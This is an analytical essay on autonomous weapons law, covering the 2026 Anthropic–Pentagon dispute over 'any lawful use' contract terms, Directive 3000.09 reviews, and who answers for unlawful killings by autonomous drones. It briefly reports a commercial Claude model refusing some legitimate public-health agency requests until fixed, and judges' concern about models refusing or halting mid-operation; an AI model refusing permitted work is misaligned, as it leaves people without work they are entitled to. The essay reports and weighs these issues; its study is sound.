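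The commander's knowledge also goes out of date. At 60 km/h, a civilian car can arrive from 30 km away in half an hour, so a commander with good surveillance may know roughly what traffic to expect. In nine hours, it can arrive from 540 km away. Front lines and roadblocks keep many cars out, but no commander can foresee everyone who might drive into the area in that time.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published realistic scenarios for working through such problems (Puscas 2026, *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*). The four missions below are simpler, but they show where Schmitt's reply is convincing.

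| Mission | What the commander must know in advance | Does the reply work? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at missiles far out at sea for a few minutes | That no friendly or civilian aircraft will match the profile | Yes |
| Drones attack tanks in four km² of empty desert for half an hour | That no civilians are near and the crews are unlikely to surrender | Usually |
| A drone hunts radars across 100 km² for nine hours | Who will be near any radar that switches on | Only if civilians are far from all of them |
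| A drone hunts armed people in a town for a day | Who will be a civilian, wounded or surrendering at each moment | No |

The radar mission shows that a distinctive target solves only part of the problem. The drone may identify a radar perfectly after eight hours, but the strike could still be disproportionate if the enemy has put the radar on the roof of an apartment block. Schmitt's desert example also leaves out surrender. Even if a remote desert has no civilians, soldiers can still surrender there.

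Supervision has more effect than any other feature on whether an autonomous weapon can comply with the laws of war. An operator who can watch the weapon and stop it makes a fresh judgment at each check, so the time that matters runs from the last check, not from launch. A weapon that operates for nine hours with a good video link may be safer than one that operates for half an hour without such a link, if the operator has time to check the video.

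The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) recognises a separate category of cases, in which a weapon selects specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. Schmitt's reply requires the most of the commander in these cases. In 2013 he could call them hypothetical, and he wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had left the drawing board. That claim was doubtful even then, given the Harpy, and it is much harder to maintain after the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

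Schmitt also assured readers that no country was contemplating weapons that would hunt without restrictions such as a set area or type of target. The drones allegedly tested near Chasiv Yar were restricted to an area but, according to the source, could destroy anything inside it. To launch them lawfully, a commander would have had to know that no civilians were in the area, and that no soldier there was wounded or would try to surrender before the drones arrived. Surveillance might have shown that no civilians were there, but in the middle of a battle nobody could have been confident about the soldiers.

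## Is it enough that a use is lawful?

The law of war already forbids some uses of autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration argues that companies selling AI to the armed forces should not add restrictions of their own. In its view, elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the limits set by law. This argument combines a political claim, that companies shouldn't decide how a country fights, with a much less convincing legal claim, that existing law forbids everything worth forbidding.

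### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually have usage policies that list things customers may not do with their models. In his January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave them 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

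The clause doesn't commit the Pentagon to building autonomous weapons or to any other particular use. But it leaves the government as the only party that can decide against a legal use of a model, even if the armed forces ought not to use it that way.

### The break with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those two prohibitions in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up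 to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that offers AI models to the department's three million staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove most but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months.

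Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the exclusions.

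Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The war on Iran began the following day, and the Pentagon reportedly still relied on Claude in it.

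### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In the California case, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

| Question | California district court | Washington appeals court |
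|---|---|---|
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Could Hegseth reasonably call it a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Does the designation under that law stand? | No | Yes |

Lin relied heavily on the fact that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press, and Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the constitutional right to free speech.

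She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." These facts count against the government, but a buyer can need a product while distrusting its maker, and negotiators often keep talking after a threat.

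Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin's findings don't fully resolve this concern, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests can fail during an operation even if no one at Anthropic intervenes. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But testers can look for refusals, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use. The exclusions at issue were also contract terms, which cannot make a model stop.

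At the May hearing, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks supported the Pentagon's case, but they also support Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If officials can't predict whether a model will carry out an order, they can't be confident about what it will attack.

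The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of defence contracts, but Lin blocked the widest penalties: Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department had told her court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

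Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals give the prediction some support, but we would also need to know how often the court turned such requests down.

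Neither court had to decide whether AI models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether "any lawful use" is a wise rule. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction may rule out very little, because department policy lets commanders exercise all the required judgment before launch.

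OpenAI also relied on practical measures, such as running its models only on cloud servers and not on weapons. This makes it hard to use the models in a drone that has lost its radio link, but software on a server could still pick targets for a drone with a working link. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. That seems too harsh, since a technical limit works whether or not the customer keeps its word.

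Google reportedly agreed in April to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". Its contract is said to list autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as an unintended use, but to give Google no veto over lawful operations. Some employees at both companies disagreed with their employers' approach, or at least sympathised with Anthropic's. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a court brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities.

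### Trump's June memorandum

On 5 June Trump extended much of the Pentagon's position to all the national security agencies in a memorandum published by the White House. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year but must report it to the president's science and national-security advisers within 30 days.

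The ban on remote shutdown is easy to defend, because nobody wants a supplier to be able to switch off a missile defence during an attack. Under the ban, a company that discovers a dangerous flaw needs the government's approval before it can materially change the system, but the government has an obvious interest in agreeing.

Nguyen and Horowitz interpret the rule on ending contracts as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The wording is less definite. It does not include the phrase "any lawful use", and a company that has only a promise in a contract cannot disable anything. But the officials who would judge whether a company's conduct breaks the policy also want such promises removed.

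Trump also prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, regards the memorandum's assurances about rights as lip service. Even if they are sincere, the assurances do not address Anthropic's objection, which was to legal surveillance.

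The accountability provision is also narrower than it sounds. Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for "these obligations", and the obligations he had just listed concern civil liberties and Americans' privacy. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the provision the same way in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The provision adds little to the existing rules on who is responsible for deaths in combat.

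### The case for leaving it to the government

Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's budget, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of a software company. If Anthropic may forbid autonomous weapons because it thinks they are unsafe, another supplier could forbid strikes on a country where it does business. That should make supporters of strict limits on AI uncomfortable too, since the next company's values may be worse.

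Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do and what they may do with it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to an exclusion. An officer facing incoming missiles could hardly do that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage rules, and the company presumably meant to be flexible by offering exceptions. But private limits still pose a problem, because somebody has to interpret them when an unexpected case arises.

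The boundaries are also unclear. Anduril's Altius drones can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on their orders, so a contract's ban on "fully autonomous" weapons might apply to the same drone under some orders but not others. If a system uses models from three companies, each with its own exclusions, officers may do only what all three contracts allow, and they need lawyers to work out what that is.

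Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument about dependability for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier of critical AI creates by keeping control over lawful uses. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

That concession distinguishes refusing to sell from controlling what the government does. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but three days earlier he had told the company that he had many other suppliers. If that was true, Anthropic could keep its product out of a weapon, but the Pentagon could still build one with another supplier.

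The charge would be fairer if every leading company imposed the same exclusion. A few executives would then be restricting an elected government in practice, especially if their models were far better than the alternatives. Even then, the government could build its own models or adapt open-source ones, and Trump's memorandum provides for both. So the democratic argument gives the government good reason to switch suppliers or pay for an alternative, but not to punish a company that refuses.

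### The case for a supplier's limits

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each exclusion. On surveillance, he argued that the law is out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. That mattered less when nobody had time to read them all, but AI can assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence.

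Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This objection could stop applying if the models improve. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Much of what makes a weapon unsafe isn't illegal, although a commander may not use one that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. The law of war protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but it does not protect an army from its own weapons. The Patriot missiles that killed three allied airmen in 2003 therefore did not violate it merely by hitting the wrong side. The law of war also doesn't forbid an automatic response that is aimed at a legitimate target and harms no civilians, even if the response turns a skirmish into a war.

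Developers know a lot about how their models fail because they train and test them. But the Pentagon knows far more about weapons, and Anthropic can't see how Claude performs in military use. Anthropic's judgment is therefore a serious warning, but not conclusive. Error rates from realistic tests would be better evidence than either side's assurances, but neither side appears to have published such rates.

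The exclusions were also weaker than one might think from the argument about them. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak. The exclusions did give the Pentagon's lawyers one more binding document to consider, and a breach would have given Anthropic grounds to end the contract. They were a modest safeguard that depended, as the law often does, on the good faith of the people using the system.

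### What the Pentagon's own rules require

American law contains no general rule that a person must approve each attack. The main safeguards specific to autonomous weapons are in a Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. Before such a weapon enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

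At the first review, the officials check whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, whether the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and how the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, developers must have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it misbehaves. Lawyers must also have completed a full legal review.

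This process goes further than the law of war. The Directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which include attacks on friendly troops and anyone else the commander didn't mean to attack. So it covers much of what worried Amodei, provided the department follows it and the weapon is not exempt.

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use in an autonomous mode | A drone that steers itself to a target the pilot chose |
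| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by equipment | A ship's Phalanx gun |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against equipment | A gun on an uncrewed ship that shoots down drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A device that jams a drone's electronics |

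The exemptions mostly match the cases in which speed is a good reason for automation. But "materiel" (military equipment) normally includes aircraft, so a weapon exempt because it fires only at materiel can apparently still kill a pilot. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on how the armed forces intend to use them, since the same drone may be capable of more autonomy. The Directive does require commanders to get approval before they use an exempt weapon in a way that would have needed review.

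Experiments are another gap, because a weapon counts as "fielded" when it becomes available for operational use, not when troops try it in tests, exercises or experiments. Officials can reasonably want to experiment before deciding whether to field a weapon. But Hegseth's strategy calls for continuous field experiments that put AI "in operators' hands", and units that have trained with a weapon for months will want to take it to war.

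### Waivers and who can change the rules

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The Directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. Even with a waiver, the armed services must still test weapons and arrange legal reviews under other parts of the Directive.

Waivers exist for a sensible reason. If an enemy begins using a new kind of drone and an untried defence might save a base, people could die while that defence spends months in review. The same reasoning is much weaker for a weapon that seeks out and attacks people far from any base.

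Hegseth's strategy created another route, the monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set it up. Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and he negotiated with Anthropic over its exclusions. Nothing suggests that he has misused these roles, but he is responsible for removing obstacles while also holding an approval that can block a weapon.

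Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the Directive. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires notice of waivers. Members who receive a notice can ask questions, hold a hearing or withhold money, but the department doesn't need their permission. The notices don't have to be public, so outsiders may never learn that a weapon skipped review.

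The department can rewrite the whole Directive in much the same way. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, approved the 2023 version without a vote in Congress, and one of her successors can replace it with a signature. A policy that officials can change quickly is useful when the technology moves fast. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, says that a new policy on AI may be out of date within six months. But officials can also weaken the Directive quickly, and they may do so just when they most want to use a weapon that the old version would have delayed.

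### The revision that was due in September

In the June memorandum, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive, and told him to review it every year after that. He specified little about the content, only that the new version must promote "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that it must fit the memorandum's other policies, which include faster deployment and rigorous testing.

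No new text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 version was cleared for public release, so keeping a revision secret would be a change. Until the department publishes a text, nobody outside it can say whether the senior review is still required.

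Before the deadline, a defence official told NOTUS that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. It is a common mistake to think the Directive requires this. It sets out how officials can approve weapons that need no operator once activated. The official may have meant that people always decide to deploy the weapon, but the department was still reassuring the public by citing a rule it doesn't have.

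Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They do have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but they had the same interest in 2003, when the Army sent Patriot to Iraq with an identification system that had performed badly in training. Horowitz still wants Congress to put the role of human judgment into law.

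### What the Senate would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would do part of that. Besides its clause on nuclear weapons, it would forbid the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the Directive's testing rules into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Another provision would restrict the use of AI to track people or groups in the United States whose activities the Constitution protects, which overlaps with Anthropic's other exclusion.

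The bill takes its wording on human judgment from the Directive, and NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what such judgment would involve. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each proposed target might satisfy the requirement. Still, the Pentagon could no longer remove the requirement by itself, and it would extend to planning attacks, whereas the Directive covers only weapons. The requirement would apparently apply to Maven.

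The reporting rules may matter more than the phrase. If Congress knew how long reviewers spent on each target and how many errors they caught, it could judge whether their approval was a meaningful check. Without those figures, it would have to accept the department's assurance that its level of judgment was appropriate.

These provisions, like the nuclear clause, had not become law by early December. If Congress drops them from the final act, most of the rules on autonomous weapons will still be the department's own.

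### Who decides what is lawful

In practice, "any lawful use" usually means any use that the government's lawyers consider lawful. They are often careful and sometimes say no. But they work for the organisation that wants to act, they may interpret the law in secret, and it can take years for anyone else to test their view.

A government can treat a use as lawful for years before a court rules that it isn't. From 2006 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, collected records of most Americans' phone calls under an order from a secret court. The government considered this lawful under the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised it. A supplier that had promised to support any lawful use would have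 had no reason to object for those nine years.

Judges are even less likely to review attacks abroad. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 the full appeals court in Washington, which Anthropic has now asked for a rehearing, dismissed the case, holding that judges should not decide whether such a strike was justified. The government therefore never had to prove in court that it had chosen the right target.

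Military lawyers can also advise against a strike, soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and the armed forces can prosecute their own members. These checks are valuable, and a company's usage policy cannot replace them. But most operate inside the chain of command, and people outside it seldom see the evidence.

A finding that a use is lawful strongly supports a policy when someone independent has seen the facts and was free to conclude the opposite. The support is much weaker when the weapon's user made the finding alone. Even an independent finding establishes only that the law permits the use, not that the weapon works, is safe for friendly troops or is wise to use.

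Both sides' contract terms might have allowed officers to use AI to plan the strike on the school at Minab, which a United Nations mission suspects was a war crime. If officers believed that the site was a military base, they would have considered the attack lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would have allowed them to use AI to plan it. Anthropic's exclusions would have allowed it too, because a person apparently approved the target. To prevent such a strike, someone had to compare an old satellite image with a new one, which neither term required.

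## Who answers for an unlawful killing?

American officials say that commanders remain accountable for what their weapons do. But a court can convict a commander only if the facts fit some offence, and a victim's family can collect compensation only if someone is legally liable to pay it. With an autonomous weapon, everyone involved may have a good defence.

A brigade commander sends an autonomous drone to search ten square kilometres of farmland for an hour and destroy any armoured troop carrier it finds. The commander knows that ambulances use a road through the area and checks the test results before launch. The drone spared every ambulance in 3,000 trials. An operator switches it on, and forty minutes later it destroys an ambulance, killing the driver, a nurse and a wounded patient. Investigators find that dried mud had hidden the red cross and altered the vehicle's outline, and that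 nobody had tested the software on muddy ambulances.

### The commander and the operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at medical vehicles and staff. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a factual mistake is a defence if it removes the required mental element. The commander has this defence because he or she meant to destroy troop carriers and expected the drone not to attack ambulances. The operator has the same defence.

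The outcome changes if the operator was watching live video, recognised the ambulance in time to stop the attack and let it continue. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, a law review article on autonomous weapons, treats cases like that as easy. Crootof's other easy cases involve a programmer who makes a weapon attack civilians and a commander who recklessly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a city. The hard case for Crootof is one where nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

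Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that guilt is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably. That is true of a defect nobody knew about, but unpredictability can also count against a commander. A commander takes a serious risk by launching a weapon that they know may attack the wrong target when they have no idea how often it will.

Ordinary murder law can be stricter about mistakes. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, which killed 298 people. The judges accepted that the men's side might have mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. But the defendants were not lawful combatants, so they had no right to shoot at any aircraft. Regular soldiers are allowed to attack military targets, so an honest mistake usually protects them from a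 murder charge.

Service members who are not charged with a crime may still face discipline. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. Although people made every decision in the attack, the US military charged none of them with a crime, because they had not intended to attack a hospital. It disciplined 16 service members.

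### Command responsibility

If a soldier had deliberately shot the ambulance crew, Article 28 of the Rome Statute might make the commander criminally responsible too. It covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated. This doctrine of command responsibility developed largely from the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines.

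The drone can't form an intent, so it can't commit a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that command responsibility would therefore never apply to a fully autonomous weapon's actions. A court could try to stretch "forces" to include machines, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and give the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

A commander who supervises soldiers can be guilty because he "should have known" what they were about to do, a standard close to negligence. If he replaces those soldiers with drones, the prosecution has to prove that he acted with intent and knowledge. His legal risk falls, even though the danger to ambulances may be the same.

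Command responsibility still applies to crimes committed by the people who work with the machine. If the operator had secretly set the drone to hunt ambulances, the operator would be the subordinate who committed the crime, and a commander who ignored the warning signs could also be guilty.

### The programmer and the manufacturer

The engineers who trained the software have an even better defence than the commander. Article 25 covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the engineers had no such purpose when they left pictures of muddy ambulances out of the training data. They may also have finished their work years before the war, and a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch also worried that it would be hard to work out which of many people caused a failure. Crootof answers that courts deal with such questions all the time.

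The ICC can try only human beings, so it can't convict the manufacturer. But the victims' families might sue the company for selling a defective product. In the United States, such a company will probably rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court decided that a supplier has a defence if three things are true:

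1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026), suppliers generally don't have this defence when the government bought a stock model or didn't mention the defect in its specifications. If the army bought the drone's recognition software off the shelf, or the contract said nothing about dirty vehicles, the company may have to defend its design. The Pentagon's plan to buy the newest commercial AI models quickly could therefore leave AI companies more exposed to liability than companies that build weapons to detailed military designs.

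In *Hencely*, a suicide bomber injured a soldier at an American base in Afghanistan. The soldier sued the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, who worked at the base. The Court held by six votes to three that federal law did not block the suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the lax supervision.

The ambulance victims face a further obstacle because the American military fired at them. In *Koohi v. United States of America* (1992), relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the makers of the ship's Aegis system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the claim, holding that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in combat.

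It is unclear how much of that ruling still stands after *Hencely*. The families could argue that the army had ordered a drone that spares ambulances, so the company failed to follow the army's instructions, much as the contractor in Afghanistan allegedly did. The company could reply that the military decided to send an armed drone into that area. Both arguments are reasonable, and *Hencely* doesn't resolve the dispute because the victim in that case was an American soldier on his own base.

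Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military, demanding secret documents and questioning commanders in court. That would probably happen here. The manufacturer would want to know why the commander chose that road, and the army would have strong reasons not to answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) points out that Congress could protect contractors by statute, as it has for nuclear weapons testing.

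### The state

In principle, the state is the easiest to hold responsible. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Under the general law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state that commits a wrongful act must make full reparation, which may include restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or apologising. The victims don't have to prove that any individual committed a crime. Soldiers launched the drone, so the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

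A state is liable for a killing only if it broke a rule. Attackers have to take feasible precautions, and lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces took those precautions but attacked an ambulance by mistake. If it doesn't, the families of those killed have no claim. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) describes this as a gap built into the law of armed conflict, because nobody is liable for harm that was lawful but unintended.

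In the ambulance case, the families have a good answer, because testing the software on muddy vehicles was feasible and the army didn't do it. The commander was entitled to rely on the tests, and perhaps no single tester was badly at fault, but the state is responsible for their combined work. State responsibility is therefore better suited than criminal law to failures spread across a large organisation, because criminal law requires one guilty person.

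The families then need a court that will hear the claim. In *Koohi* the relatives also sued the US government, but the court held that the government was immune because the crew had been in combat. The judges wrote that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. Iran took a separate case to the International Court of Justice in May 1989, according to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990). The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction and settled in 1996, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. So the families were paid, but only after seven years and because a government took up their case.

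### If the commander knew of a 10% error rate

Suppose instead that tests showed the drone mistakes one ambulance in ten for a troop carrier, and that the commander read the results before launching it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the drone destroys at least one of *n* ambulances is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Ambulances the drone meets | Chance that it destroys at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
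| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 44 | 99% |

If the commander expected one ambulance, Article 30 probably still prevents a conviction. In 2014, the ICC's appeals judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga interpreted "will occur" as virtual certainty, and a 10% chance is far from that. But a commander who expects one ambulance a day and sends the drone out every day for 44 days can be almost certain of destroying at least one. It isn't clear that judges would combine the risks from separate missions. They would also have to decide whether someone who hoped to hit troop carriers had directed an attack at ambulances.

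Other courts may require less. Additional Protocol I makes certain serious violations crimes if people commit them "wilfully". The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol says this includes recklessness, when someone isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for some war crimes. By this standard, the commander could be guilty after a single mission, especially if a drone with a video link was available and an operator could have checked each target.

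The commander's knowledge affects the other routes too:

| Route | Result when the commander knew of the 10% rate |
|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A senior officer may be liable for failing to stop the commander, if the launch was itself a crime |
| Programmer | Still not guilty without a purpose of helping the crime |
| Manufacturer | A company that disclosed the rate has a better defence than one that hid it |
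| State | Much more likely to owe compensation, because its forces knew of the danger |

Article 28 did not apply in the original case because only a machine had attacked the ambulance. If launching the drone was a crime, the commander who launched it counts as a human subordinate whom a general should have controlled. Evidence that people knew about an error rate can therefore move responsibility up the chain of command.

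A recklessness rule also gives commanders a reason not to ask about error rates, so it works well only if someone else has a duty to measure those rates and tell the commander.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns may come to follow rules that its makers did not write and its users can't foresee. He concluded that nobody is responsible for some of what such a machine does, and he called this a "responsibility gap".

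Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The designers aren't responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control, or for limitations that they disclosed to the buyer.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets.
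4. The machine isn't responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow's example is a much more sophisticated machine than the ambulance drone. It recognises that a group of soldiers wants to surrender and bombs them anyway, for reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, its user may be responsible in the way an artillery officer is for a shell that lands in the wrong place. On that view, the ambulance case probably has no responsibility gap, because the commander can be morally responsible even with a defence to a criminal charge.

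The third premise is the weakest. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, and can be morally responsible because they are in command. His argument is persuasive about control, since the commander could have kept the drone on the ground or given it a smaller area. But it doesn't settle whether the commander knew enough to be held responsible, which matters most in the ambulance case because the commander had no reason to expect the mistake.

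Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the same premise using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Sparrow thought that child soldiers are independent enough to weaken their commanders' responsibility but too immature to bear it themselves. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and gave weapons to abducted children, was plainly responsible for the killings they committed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is at least negligent, and so is giving it to a machine if the person knew or should have known that the machine wasn't good enough.

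Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility should be shared through the military chain of command. The people who ordered the drone, approved its tests and chose the road can each answer for their own part. This fits how armies work better than searching for one culprit does, but it may leave each person with so small a share that nobody faces any consequences.

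The first premise is also open to doubt, because some deaths in ordinary war are nobody's fault. A gun crew may check its target carefully and fire, only for an ambulance to turn the corner before the shell lands. Sparrow admits that such accidents happen but distinguishes an occasional accident from a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. That distinction is fair, but whether it counts against a particular drone depends on how often the drone makes mistakes that nobody could have foreseen.

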